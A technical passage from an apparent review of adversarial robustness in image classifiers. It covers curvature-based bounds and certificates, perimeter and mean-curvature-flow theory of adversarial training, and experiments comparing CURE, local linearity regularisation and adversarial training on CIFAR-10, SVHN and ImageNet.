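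A loss can also be linear and steep, like the earlier example $0.3 + 10u + 10v$. In the 2018 theorem with $c = 1$, the lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation is 0.25 both for a linear loss with a gradient of length 4 and for a loss with a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 24.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their conclusion about curvature holds when the other quantities stay fixed, which they do not under adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman found that adversarial training considerably reduced both the gradients and the linearization error, so the theorem alone does not show that lower curvature caused the larger margins.

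The loss gap can also change. If the gap, gradient and curvature all fall to a tenth of their values, the bounds do not change. Finlay and Oberman use this kind of cancellation to explain one form of gradient masking. Raising the softmax temperature divides all the logits by a constant, which shrinks the gradients but also brings the class probabilities closer together, so the gap shrinks too.

Where the loss has a non-zero gradient $g$, the gradient matters more than the curvature for small enough perturbations. Opazo proves that no bound based only on curvature can hold near such a point. A short step of length $\rho$ along the gradient raises the loss by about $\rho\|g\|$, while a quadratic term is proportional to $\rho^2$ and is therefore smaller than this increase when $\rho$ is small enough.

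Opazo also tested this on five CIFAR-10 networks by perturbing the features in the last hidden layer. When the perturbation was 0.1 per cent of the feature vector's length, the slope term in Walter and colleagues' certificate was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. At 1 per cent, the two terms were about equal.

A boundary can also be sharply curved but far away. Suppose a wrong class occupies a ball of radius 0.1 whose nearest point is 5 units from the image. Every principal curvature of the boundary has magnitude 10, but the margin is 5. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 leaves the image much more vulnerable, because a perturbation 50 times smaller can reach it.

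Negative loss curvature can even make the smallest perturbation larger. With $c = 1$, a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of −0.4 in every direction, the loss rises more and more slowly, and the smallest perturbation has length 1.38, compared with 1 for a linear loss. If the curvature is below −0.5, the quadratic loss never reaches the threshold. A penalty on the size of all eigenvalues would discourage this protective negative curvature as well as harmful positive curvature.

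Walter and colleagues argue that for a network to stay robust beyond a small neighbourhood, the loss has to curve sharply away from the data manifold, the part of input space where natural data lie.

### Certificates from limits on curvature

The lower bound in the 2018 theorem becomes a real guarantee if $\nu$ is replaced by a number that the curvature provably never exceeds. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive such a certificate for logits. If the true class leads a rival by $c$, the difference has slope $\|g\|$ at the image, and $K$ limits how fast its gradient can change, then the $\ell_2$ distance to their boundary is at least

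$$\frac{2c}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + 2Kc}}$$

The smallest value over all rivals is a lower bound on the margin.

The usual alternative divides the lead by the steepest slope that the difference can have anywhere. With a lead of 1 and a maximum slope of 2, it certifies a distance of 0.5. If the slope at the image is only 1, the curvature certificate certifies a larger distance whenever $K$ is below 4. The curvature certificate therefore helps most when the difference is much less steep near the image than elsewhere and $K$ is small.

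Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use curvature limits in a different way. Let $f$ be the logit difference. They minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x' - x\|^2 + \eta f(x')$$

over all inputs $x'$. On the boundary $f = 0$, so for any $\eta$ the minimum is no larger than half the squared distance to the boundary. If the eigenvalues of the Hessian of $f$ always lie between $m < 0$ and $M > 0$, the expression is convex for $-1/M \le \eta \le -1/m$, and a standard optimiser can find the minimum. They choose the $\eta$ that gives the highest lower bound. If the minimising input happens to lie on the boundary, it is provably the closest boundary point for that pair of classes.

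On MNIST this condition held for 44 per cent of inputs in a two-layer network, but only after training with a penalty on the curvature bound. With ordinary training it held for 2 per cent. The bound multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices and becomes very loose in deeper networks:

| Layers | Mean certified $\ell_2$ distance, ordinary training | With a curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.847 |
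| 3 | 0.069 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 1.053 |

The penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1 percentage point in these networks. Unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi certify only against the class with the second-highest logit, so the boundary with another class could be closer. Their main method also requires smooth activations such as the sigmoid and does not apply directly to ReLU networks.

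Singla and Feizi also found high curvature in small MNIST networks trained against PGD. This does not necessarily conflict with the lower curvature that others measured after adversarial training, because those studies measured the average curvature of the loss, while Singla and Feizi looked at the extreme curvature of the logits. But this certificate needs a limit on curvature over all inputs, which low average curvature near images does not provide.

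Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty. It was 62.1 per cent accurate, and 52.1 per cent of test images had certificates for an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. The same architecture with ordinary training had almost the same accuracy but no certificates at that budget.

Researchers can also use curvature limits to prove that an adversarial example exists. For another network, these proofs and the robustness certificates placed robust accuracy between 47.2 and 49.7 per cent. PGD had already lowered the upper bound to 48.5 per cent, so the proofs did not narrow the range.

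A single curvature limit for the whole input space ignores how flat the loss may be at a particular image. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, use the local Hessian and add a provable limit $J$ on how fast it changes. A perturbation of length $\alpha$ then raises a smooth function by at most

$$\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(\nu, 0)\,\alpha^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}J\alpha^3$$

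This is the expression used to derive the 2018 lower bound, with the missing error term added. For $c = 1$, $\|g\| = 1$, $\nu = 4$ and $J = 6$, the added term reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.50 to 0.47.

So far the method has been tested on a small network that steers a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. At the looser of two tolerances it took 109 seconds, compared with 320 for a bound that uses only the local gradient and a curvature limit. At the tighter tolerance it took 531 seconds, barely less than the simpler bound's 555.

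## What can be proved about the effect of adversarial training on a boundary

For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss has an exact formula, which explains why adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data. No comparable formula exists for deep networks. Mathematicians have mostly studied idealised classifiers that can have any boundary, and have proved that adversarial training of these classifiers adds a penalty on the boundary's length (or surface area, in more than two dimensions).

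### The worst-case loss of a linear classifier

Take a linear score $w^\top x + b$, labels $y = \pm 1$, and a loss $\phi(z)$ that falls as $z = y(w^\top x + b)$ rises, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $z$ by $y\,w^\top\delta$. If $\delta$ has $\ell_2$ length at most $\epsilon$, this change is never below $-\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and the perturbation $-\epsilon y\,w/\|w\|_2$ reaches that value. Since $\phi$ is decreasing,

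$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \phi\big(y(w^\top (x+\delta) + b)\big) = \phi\big(y(w^\top x + b) - \epsilon\|w\|_2\big)$$

The $\ell_\infty$ formula for logistic regression has the same form, with $\|w\|_1$ in place of $\|w\|_2$.

For a correctly classified point with margin $M$, the score $y(w^\top x+b)$ equals $\|w\|_2 M$, so the worst-case loss is $\phi(\|w\|_2(M-\epsilon))$. Ordinary training can lower the loss of such a point by scaling up $w$ and $b$ together, which does not move the boundary. Adversarial training can do this only if the margin exceeds $\epsilon$. If the margin is smaller, scaling up the weights raises the worst-case loss, and training can bring that loss close to zero only by moving the boundary.

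In the earlier ten-point comparison of minimum and average margins, the vertical boundary left two points with a margin of only 0.5, while the tilted one gave every point at least 1.8. With the logistic loss and a budget of 1, the vertical boundary's average worst-case loss is at least about 0.23, whatever the length of the weight vector. The tilted boundary's worst-case loss approaches zero as the weights grow. In ordinary training, the losses of both boundaries approach zero as the weights grow.

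### Maximum margin on separable data

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget and ordinary training both converge to the boundary with the largest minimum margin, but adversarial training converges much faster. After $T$ steps, the error in the boundary's direction is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for adversarial training and $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 steps with adversarial training and about $10^{43}$ with ordinary training.

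*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to achieve a large margin, while gradient descent with adversarial examples needs only polynomially many. Adversarial examples do not guarantee this speed with every training rule.

With an $\ell_2$ budget, adversarial training changes how soon a linear classifier reaches the maximum-margin boundary. Ordinary training would need far longer than any realistic run to get there. With other norms, adversarial training also changes the final boundary. Li and colleagues showed that this boundary maximises the $\ell_2$ margin that remains after the worst perturbation in the chosen norm. These results require a small enough budget. If the budget exceeds the largest achievable minimum margin, every straight boundary leaves some point within the attacker's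 reach, and the worst-case loss cannot approach zero.

### Adversarial risk as a penalty on the boundary

A linear boundary is flat before and after training, so these results don't show how training affects curvature. To study curved boundaries, theorists usually replace the cross-entropy with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The classifier can then be represented by the region $A$ of input space that it labels 1, with all other points labeled 0.

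Under the 0-1 loss, an attacker succeeds on a point in exactly two cases: the classifier already gets it wrong, or gets it right but has a boundary within $\epsilon$ of it. The adversarial risk, which is one minus robust accuracy, is therefore

$$R_\epsilon(A) = R_0(A) + P(\text{correctly classified and within } \epsilon \text{ of the boundary})$$

where $R_0$ is the ordinary error rate. The Bayes classifier, which chooses the more probable label at every input, minimises $R_0$.

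Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, wrote the second term as $\epsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A)$, with

$$\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big[P\big(y=0,\ x \notin A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\epsilon\big) + P\big(y=1,\ x \in A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\epsilon\big)\Big]$$

Here $A^c$ is the region with label 0. The two probabilities measure the correctly labelled data in a strip of width $\epsilon$ on each side of the boundary. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives something like the boundary's length multiplied by the density of the data.

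Suppose the data are spread evenly over a square of side 1, both labels are equally likely near the boundary, and the boundary is a straight line across the square, parallel to a side. The strips contain $2\epsilon$ of the data, half of it correctly labelled, so the penalty $\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon$ is 1, the length of the line. A boundary that zigzags at 45 degrees is 1.41 times as long and has a penalty of about 1.41 if its teeth are much larger than $\epsilon$. If the teeth are much smaller than $\epsilon$, the strips and the penalty are almost the same as for the straight line. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray call this perimeter nonlocal because it depends on everything within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. The identity is exact at every budget and for every distance measure.

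The same decomposition helps repair a weaker form of robust training, which requires a classifier to withstand only most random perturbations of a point. In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2026) point out that the original version does not penalize a thin spike of the wrong class running through a data point, because nearly all the surrounding inputs still have the right label. Their version adds the ordinary error rate to a softened boundary term, so the misclassified point counts as an error again.

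### Small budgets and the shortest boundary

Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, proved that as the budget goes to zero, the nonlocal perimeter for continuous data densities approaches the boundary's length weighted by the data density $\rho$ along it. A boundary through a dense region therefore has a larger weighted perimeter than an equally long one through a sparse region. They also proved, under additional conditions, that the optimal robust classifiers converge to a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter.

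This matters when several Bayes classifiers exist. If both labels are equally probable throughout a region, every boundary through it gives the same ordinary error. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on data with such a region, in the form of a strip. Ordinary training fitted the random labels with a heavily oscillating boundary, while adversarial training produced a much shorter one.

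When the Bayes classifier is unique, a small budget moves its boundary slightly. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derived the speed of this movement as the $\ell_2$ budget rises from zero. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of the two classes, weighted by how common each class is, so that $\rho = p_0 + p_1$. Let $\nu$ point out of the class-1 region, and let the principal curvatures $\kappa_i$ be positive for a ball. The boundary then moves along $\nu$ at speed

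$$v = -\,\frac{\nabla\rho\cdot\nu + \rho\sum_i \kappa_i}{\nabla(p_0-p_1)\cdot\nu}$$

The first term in the numerator pushes the boundary towards sparser data. The second pulls it inwards where the region bulges out, which shortens it. The denominator measures how quickly the more probable label changes across the boundary, and a sharper change means less movement. (The paper prints the difference in the denominator the other way round, which would make a disc grow. Its own worked example has the disc shrinking.)

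In that example, the data fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, and a point at distance $s$ from the centre has label 0 with probability $s$. The Bayes classifier gives label 1 to the inner disc of radius 0.5. In two dimensions, solving the paper's optimality condition gives a robust radius of

$$r(\epsilon) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(1+\sqrt{1-8\epsilon-16\epsilon^2}\Big)$$

The radius initially shrinks at the same rate as the budget grows, and is 0.44 at a budget of 0.05. It is still 0.35 at a budget of about 0.089, but beyond that point labeling every input 0 gives a lower adversarial risk than any disc, so the class-1 region disappears all at once. The speed formula does not capture this because it describes only the boundary's first infinitesimal movement.

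García Trillos and Murray relate their formula to the curvature measurements of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They say the formula suggests that adversarial training lowers curvature, but that they have not proved this.

### Mean curvature flow and shrinking islands

A boundary follows mean curvature flow when every point on it moves inwards at a speed equal to the sum of its principal curvatures. In a certain mathematical sense, this is the quickest way to reduce surface area. In *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) proved that under a modified form of adversarial training, the boundary follows a version of this flow weighted by the data density.

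The scheme starts from the Bayes classifier. Each round relabels the data with the previous classifier and penalises the new one for disagreeing with those labels. The penalty for disagreeing at a point is proportional to the point's distance from the previous boundary divided by $\epsilon$. The scheme then adds the nonlocal perimeter to this penalty. The total time $t$ is the number of rounds multiplied by $\epsilon$.

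A disc of radius $R$ in data spread evenly with density 1 shows why the distance weight is necessary. Reducing the radius by a small amount $\delta$ shortens the boundary by $2\pi\delta$ and changes the labels of an area of about $2\pi R\delta$. Without the weight, the disagreement term increases by $2\pi R\delta/\epsilon$, which is more than the decrease in length whenever $R > \epsilon$, so the disc does not shrink. The relabelled points lie on average $\delta/2$ from the old boundary, so with the weight the term increases by only $\pi R\delta^2/\epsilon$. The sum of the length and the disagreement term is then smallest at $\delta = \epsilon/R$.

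As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, this becomes

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -\frac{1}{R}, \qquad R(t) = \sqrt{R_0^2 - 2t}$$

An island of radius 1 vanishes at $t = 0.5$, while one of radius 2 lasts until $t = 2$:

| Time $t$ | Radius, starting from 1 | Radius, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 1.84 |
| 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.73 |

Small islands of one class inside another therefore disappear first. But $t$ is not a perturbation budget, since with $\epsilon = 0.01$, reaching $t = 0.5$ takes about 50 rounds, each based on the boundary from the previous round. Standard adversarial training does not solve such a sequence of relabelled problems. The theorem requires a smooth initial boundary, a convex domain and a vanishing $\epsilon$, and it applies only up to the first singularity, such as when an island vanishes or a thin neck pinches off.

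Standard adversarial training has a simpler effect on an island with clean labels. Suppose the data are evenly spread in two dimensions, every point within $R_0$ of a centre has label 1, and every other point has label 0. If a classifier labels a disc of radius $r$ close to $R_0$ as class 1, the attacker succeeds on every point between $r-\epsilon$ and $r+\epsilon$ from the centre, an area of $4\pi r\epsilon$. Shrinking the disc reduces this area until $r = R_0 - \epsilon$, where all the class-0 points are safe and further shrinking only adds errors.

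For a true island of radius $R_0$ and a budget of $\epsilon$, the best disc has radius $R_0 - \epsilon$ and is worth keeping only while $\epsilon$ is below $R_0/2$. An island of radius 1 disappears at a budget of 0.5, and under the flow it disappears at $t = 0.5$. These values match only by coincidence, since an island of radius 2 disappears at a budget of 1 but at $t = 2$ under the flow. Adversarial training can therefore reduce the margins of points in a small class region, or misclassify them, to protect the more numerous points around it.

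Islands with uncertain labels can disappear at much smaller budgets. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, consider regions of width $h$ in which the probability of the more likely label exceeds one half by about $h^\beta$, where $\beta$ describes how smoothly the probability varies. Erasing such a region adds roughly $h^{\beta+1}$ to the ordinary error. Keeping it leaves an amount of data proportional to the budget $\epsilon$ within the attacker's reach. Up to constants, every classifier incurs at least the smaller of these two amounts as extra error. With $\beta = 1$ and a budget of 0.01, erasing adds less error than keeping for regions up to about 0.1 wide, ten times the budget.

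Shortening a boundary also does not necessarily flatten it. A circle of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$, so the flow makes a circular island's boundary more curved until the island vanishes. For the island of radius 1, the curvature rises from 1 to 3.2 by $t = 0.45$. A saddle with curvature 5 in one direction and −5 in the other can also stay curved, because its curvatures sum to zero and, in evenly spread data, the flow does not move it. Paiton and colleagues found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined, so a theorem about the sum leaves the individual curvatures largely undetermined.

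### How far the boundary moves and how smooth it is

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that the distance between an optimal robust boundary and the Bayes boundary is at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ if it has corners. The theorem assumes that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. An earlier bound, in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024), was proportional to $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions, which barely falls as $\epsilon$ shrinks when $d$ is 3,072.

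Rounding off a right-angled corner of the boundary with a circle of radius $r$ shortens the boundary by about $0.43r$, which reduces the penalty by about $0.43\,\epsilon r$ but adds classification error proportional to $r^3$. The two effects balance when $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so reducing the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ by a factor of 100 reduces the radius only tenfold.

The result also holds for a large enough finite dataset. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires about $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$ points for a boundary with corners and slightly more than $\epsilon^{-2d}$ for the stronger bound on a smooth one. Even with only ten input dimensions ($d = 10$), a budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives about $10^{15}$ and $10^{20}$ points, respectively.

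A robust boundary can stay close to the Bayes boundary and still have small wiggles. One limit on these wiggles follows from a property that Morris and colleagues use in their proof. If we keep only the part of an optimal robust classifier's class-1 region that balls of radius $\epsilon$ can fill, the resulting classifier is also optimal. So there is always an optimal classifier whose boundary curves around the class-1 region no more sharply than a sphere of radius $\epsilon$. The same argument works for class 0, but it does not guarantee that a single optimal classifier satisfies both limits.

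Bungert, García Trillos and Murray had already shown that in Euclidean space at least one optimal classifier has a boundary whose normal direction varies continuously, which rules out corners. This is weaker than a bound on curvature, and other optimal classifiers may have rougher boundaries. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) found that regularity improves as the budget grows. That result is for a family of one-dimensional distributions, where a boundary consists of separate points and has no curvature.

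A stronger result may be coming. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Regularity guarantees for adversarially robust learning*, Morris announced that the robust boundary is twice continuously differentiable when the data densities are continuous and bounded, so its curvature is well defined everywhere. The abstract presents this as current work, and the 2026 paper, which Morris co-wrote, still describes the regularity of optimal robust classifiers as "not well-understood in general".

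### From idealised classifiers to networks

Lunk and colleagues bring the perimeter theory closer to practice by proving a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on finite data. Their objective includes two penalties. One is a nonlocal penalty on variation in the network's output, which corresponds to the nonlocal perimeter, and the other is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The objective is the same as that of adversarial training when the loss is absolute error, but only approximates it for cross-entropy, although the two training methods gave very similar results on CIFAR-10.

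Suppose the number of data points and hidden units grows while the budget and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates. The best networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a function $f$ that minimises the ordinary risk and, among all such functions, has the smallest value of

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_* \,\rho(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget and $\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget. The second term, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty among networks of unlimited width that represent $f$. The constant $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight-decay coefficient to the budget.

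Only the first term comes from the attacker, and it penalises slope. In this theorem, the direct penalty on bending comes from weight decay, because each ReLU unit bends the function along one flat surface and the unit's weight decay penalty is at least as large as the change in slope there. The theorem describes the best possible networks, which gradient descent may not find, and it does not extend to deep networks.

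Most of these results cover only two classes. With more classes, several regions can meet at a junction, where the boundary is not smooth. Morris and colleagues hope that their bound for boundaries with corners will help at these junctions.

The limit results also assume that the data have a positive density near the boundary, whereas a training set consists of isolated points. If training points with different labels are all more than $2\epsilon$ apart, some boundary separates the classes while staying more than $\epsilon$ from every training point. Every such boundary has zero adversarial risk on the training set under the 0-1 loss, however much it winds between the points. The perimeter penalty is also zero, so it does not favor shorter boundaries.

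This helps to reconcile the theory with *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (2022), which proves that above a certain perturbation size, robust training needs a geometrically more complex boundary than accurate training. The paper also reports that leading robust networks learned more complex boundaries than ordinary ones. An idealised classifier can shorten its boundary by giving up small regions, but a network that has to keep every training point away from the boundary may need a longer one.

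## Experiments that reduce curvature directly

The low curvature of adversarially trained networks could be a cause of their robustness or a side effect of something else adversarial training does. To find out which, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for low curvature without minimising the loss on adversarial examples. These networks withstood attacks nearly as well as adversarially trained ones, and the researchers concluded that adversarial training works by lowering curvature. Later experiments support a weaker conclusion, because curvature penalties also make the loss less steep, and networks with low curvature but a steep loss were fragile.

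### Penalising curvature with CURE

Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The ideal penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the input Hessian $H$. This sum is the square of the Frobenius norm, and it treats positive and negative curvature alike. Random directions give an estimate without the full Hessian:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_z\,\|Hz\|_2^2 \approx \frac{1}{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2$$

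The entries of $z$ are independent standard normal draws. In the two-variable example from the beginning, the eigenvalues are 10 and 0, so $Hz = (10z_1, 0)$ and its squared length averages 100.

A single random direction gives a noisy estimate. If one eigenvalue dominates, the standard deviation of $\|Hz\|_2^2$ is 1.4 times its mean. Averaging over many directions would reduce the noise, but each direction requires another gradient. CURE instead uses one direction per image, chosen because the curvature along it is likely to be high:

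$$z = \frac{\text{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\text{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|_2}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \|\nabla\ell(x+hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that the gradient points roughly along the direction of largest curvature. They used the signs of the gradient's entries because they planned to test against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, though the gradient itself gave almost the same results.

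For each batch, CURE computes the gradient at the images, moves a distance $h$ along $z$, and computes the gradient again. It multiplies the penalty by 4 for ResNet-18 or 8 for a WideResNet, adds it to the loss and updates the weights. The researchers fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 20 epochs, raising $h$ from 0 to 1.5 during the first five. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

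The length of the step is unclear. According to the paper, pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, $h = 1.5$ changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.03 brightness levels, roughly 300 times less than the budget of 8 used in the tests. On a 0–1 scale, the same $h$ would change each value by the equivalent of 6.9 levels. The 0–1 scale fits better with the stated aim of controlling curvature across a neighbourhood, not just at a point.

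CURE and FGSM training move the image in the same direction. FGSM training then lowers the loss at the new point, which a network can achieve by bending the loss surface. CURE instead penalises the difference between the gradients at the new point and the original image, and so penalises this bending.

### CURE against adversarial training

The CIFAR-10 tests used 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 brightness levels. The SVHN test used 10-step PGD with a budget of 12.

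| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.9% |
| | CURE | 91.1% | 28.4% |
| | Adversarial | 93% | 33% |

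In these tests, CURE achieved 83 to 90 per cent of the improvement from adversarial training. The researchers suggest that it fell short because a second-order penalty misses higher-order effects, or because they had not found the best penalty weight and step size. The comparison with published results is also inexact, because those networks were trained from scratch.

A penalty on gradients might only hide them from an attacker, so the researchers tested for gradient masking. On the WideResNet, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 or 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4 to 41.1 per cent. SPSA, an attack that estimates a direction from loss values without using gradients, left accuracy at 44.5 per cent. If masking had been responsible for the robustness, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did. The two attacks also reached similar logit differences for nearly every image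 in a batch of 1,000.

CURE also lowered curvature. The Frobenius norm, estimated from 100 random directions, fell during fine-tuning even though the penalty used only one direction per image. The final curvature profile closely resembled that of a network fine-tuned on DeepFool examples. Robust accuracy rose as curvature fell, but this does not show whether either change caused the other or something else caused both.

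### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin and colleagues used the local linearity measure $\gamma(\epsilon, x)$ as a training penalty. Their local linearity regularisation (LLR) minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)|$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation with the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are fixed weights. To find $\delta$, LLR starts from a random perturbation within the budget and takes several gradient steps that widen the gap. It then computes both penalties at $\delta$ and updates the network.

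Adversarial training searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, whereas LLR searches for the one where the linear approximation is least accurate, and the two can differ. In the two-variable example $0.3 + u + v + 5u^2$, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, the gap between the loss and its linear approximation reaches its maximum of 0.2 at both $(0.2, 0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 0.2)$. The first perturbation raises the loss by 0.6 and the second by 0.2. The slope penalty is 0.4 at the first and zero at the second, so it does not always reflect how steep the loss is.

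To compare methods fairly on CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues retrained the competing ones with the same architecture, a smooth activation function and a similar learning-rate schedule. One was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. The table shows their results for a WideResNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The untargeted attack raises whichever wrong logit is currently highest. The multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts.

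| Training | Unperturbed | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR, linearity penalty only | 84.75% | 50.42% | 49.38% |
| LLR, both penalties | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

The ranking of the methods depends on the attack. Adversarial training ranks first under the untargeted attack, but its accuracy drops by 5.2 points under the multi-targeted attack, compared with 1.9 points for both LLR and CURE. A more linear loss would explain their smaller drops. With a larger WideResNet, LLR reached 52.81 per cent accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, and adversarial training reached 49.79 per cent.

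The gap between CURE and adversarial training also narrows in these results, from 6.7 points under the untargeted attack to 3.4 under the multi-targeted one. Qin and colleagues also attacked previously published networks, where the gap was larger, with robust accuracy of 37.57 per cent for CURE and 44.54 per cent for adversarial training. That CURE network's ordinary accuracy was 80.76 per cent, so it may not be the original paper's WideResNet, which had 83.1 per cent. Retraining raised robust accuracy for both methods, an improvement Qin and colleagues attribute largely to the learning-rate schedule. The retest is not completely independent, because Fawzi co-wrote both papers.

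LLR brought a larger improvement on ImageNet. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, its accuracy under the untargeted attack was 47.0 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent for adversarial training, and it was 3.5 points more accurate on unperturbed images. It needed 2 search steps per batch instead of 30, and finished training in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The evaluation used only 1,000 images and no multi-targeted attack, which would have had to try 999 wrong classes for each image.

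LLR's advantage disappeared at a budget of 16/255, where its accuracy under attack was 6.1 per cent and that of adversarial training was 6.3 per cent. LLR's accuracy on unperturbed images was also 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large to be meaningful, because some perturbations visibly erased objects or added faint images of other things.

On CIFAR-10, the linearity penalty alone matched adversarial training. On ImageNet it reached 41.3 per cent, so most of LLR's advantage there came from adding the slope penalty. The linearity penalty limits slope as well as curvature because, as shown earlier, a cross-entropy loss that is low at the image and nearly linear throughout the budget cannot be steep.

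### Low curvature without robustness

A curvature penalty can fall without any change to the boundary. In the earlier example, a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 4 gives an image a score of 2. Dividing the weights and offset by ten lowers the loss curvature at the image from 1.7 to 0.04 but leaves the margin at 0.5. The ordinary loss discourages this rescaling, because it rises from 0.13 to 0.60 as the classifier loses confidence. Lower confidence alone cannot explain CURE's results, since rescaling the logits does not change true robust accuracy.

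In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) separated curvature from slope by defining normalised curvature as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the loss Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged.

The ratio still depends on the scale of the logits. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, it equals $p\|w\|_2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. In the example above, the ratio is 3.5, and multiplying the weights and offset by ten raises it to 40, although the boundary is flat in both cases.

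To lower normalised curvature, Srinivas and colleagues bounded it by a sum over the layers. Each layer contributes its own curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers up to and including it. They then limited those slopes and replaced ReLU with a function of adjustable curvature:

$$s_0(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2}$$

For large $\beta$ this activation function is almost a ReLU, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the straight line $x/2$. The network learns a value of $\beta$ for each activation layer, and the training objective penalises large values.

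They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and averaged each geometric measure over test images. The last column gives accuracy under a targeted version of PGD that is also part of AutoAttack:

| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 270.9 | 22.1% |
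| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 23.7% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70.4 | 23.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 | 50.3% |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 | 52.5% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116.3 | 50.1% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 | 55.2% |

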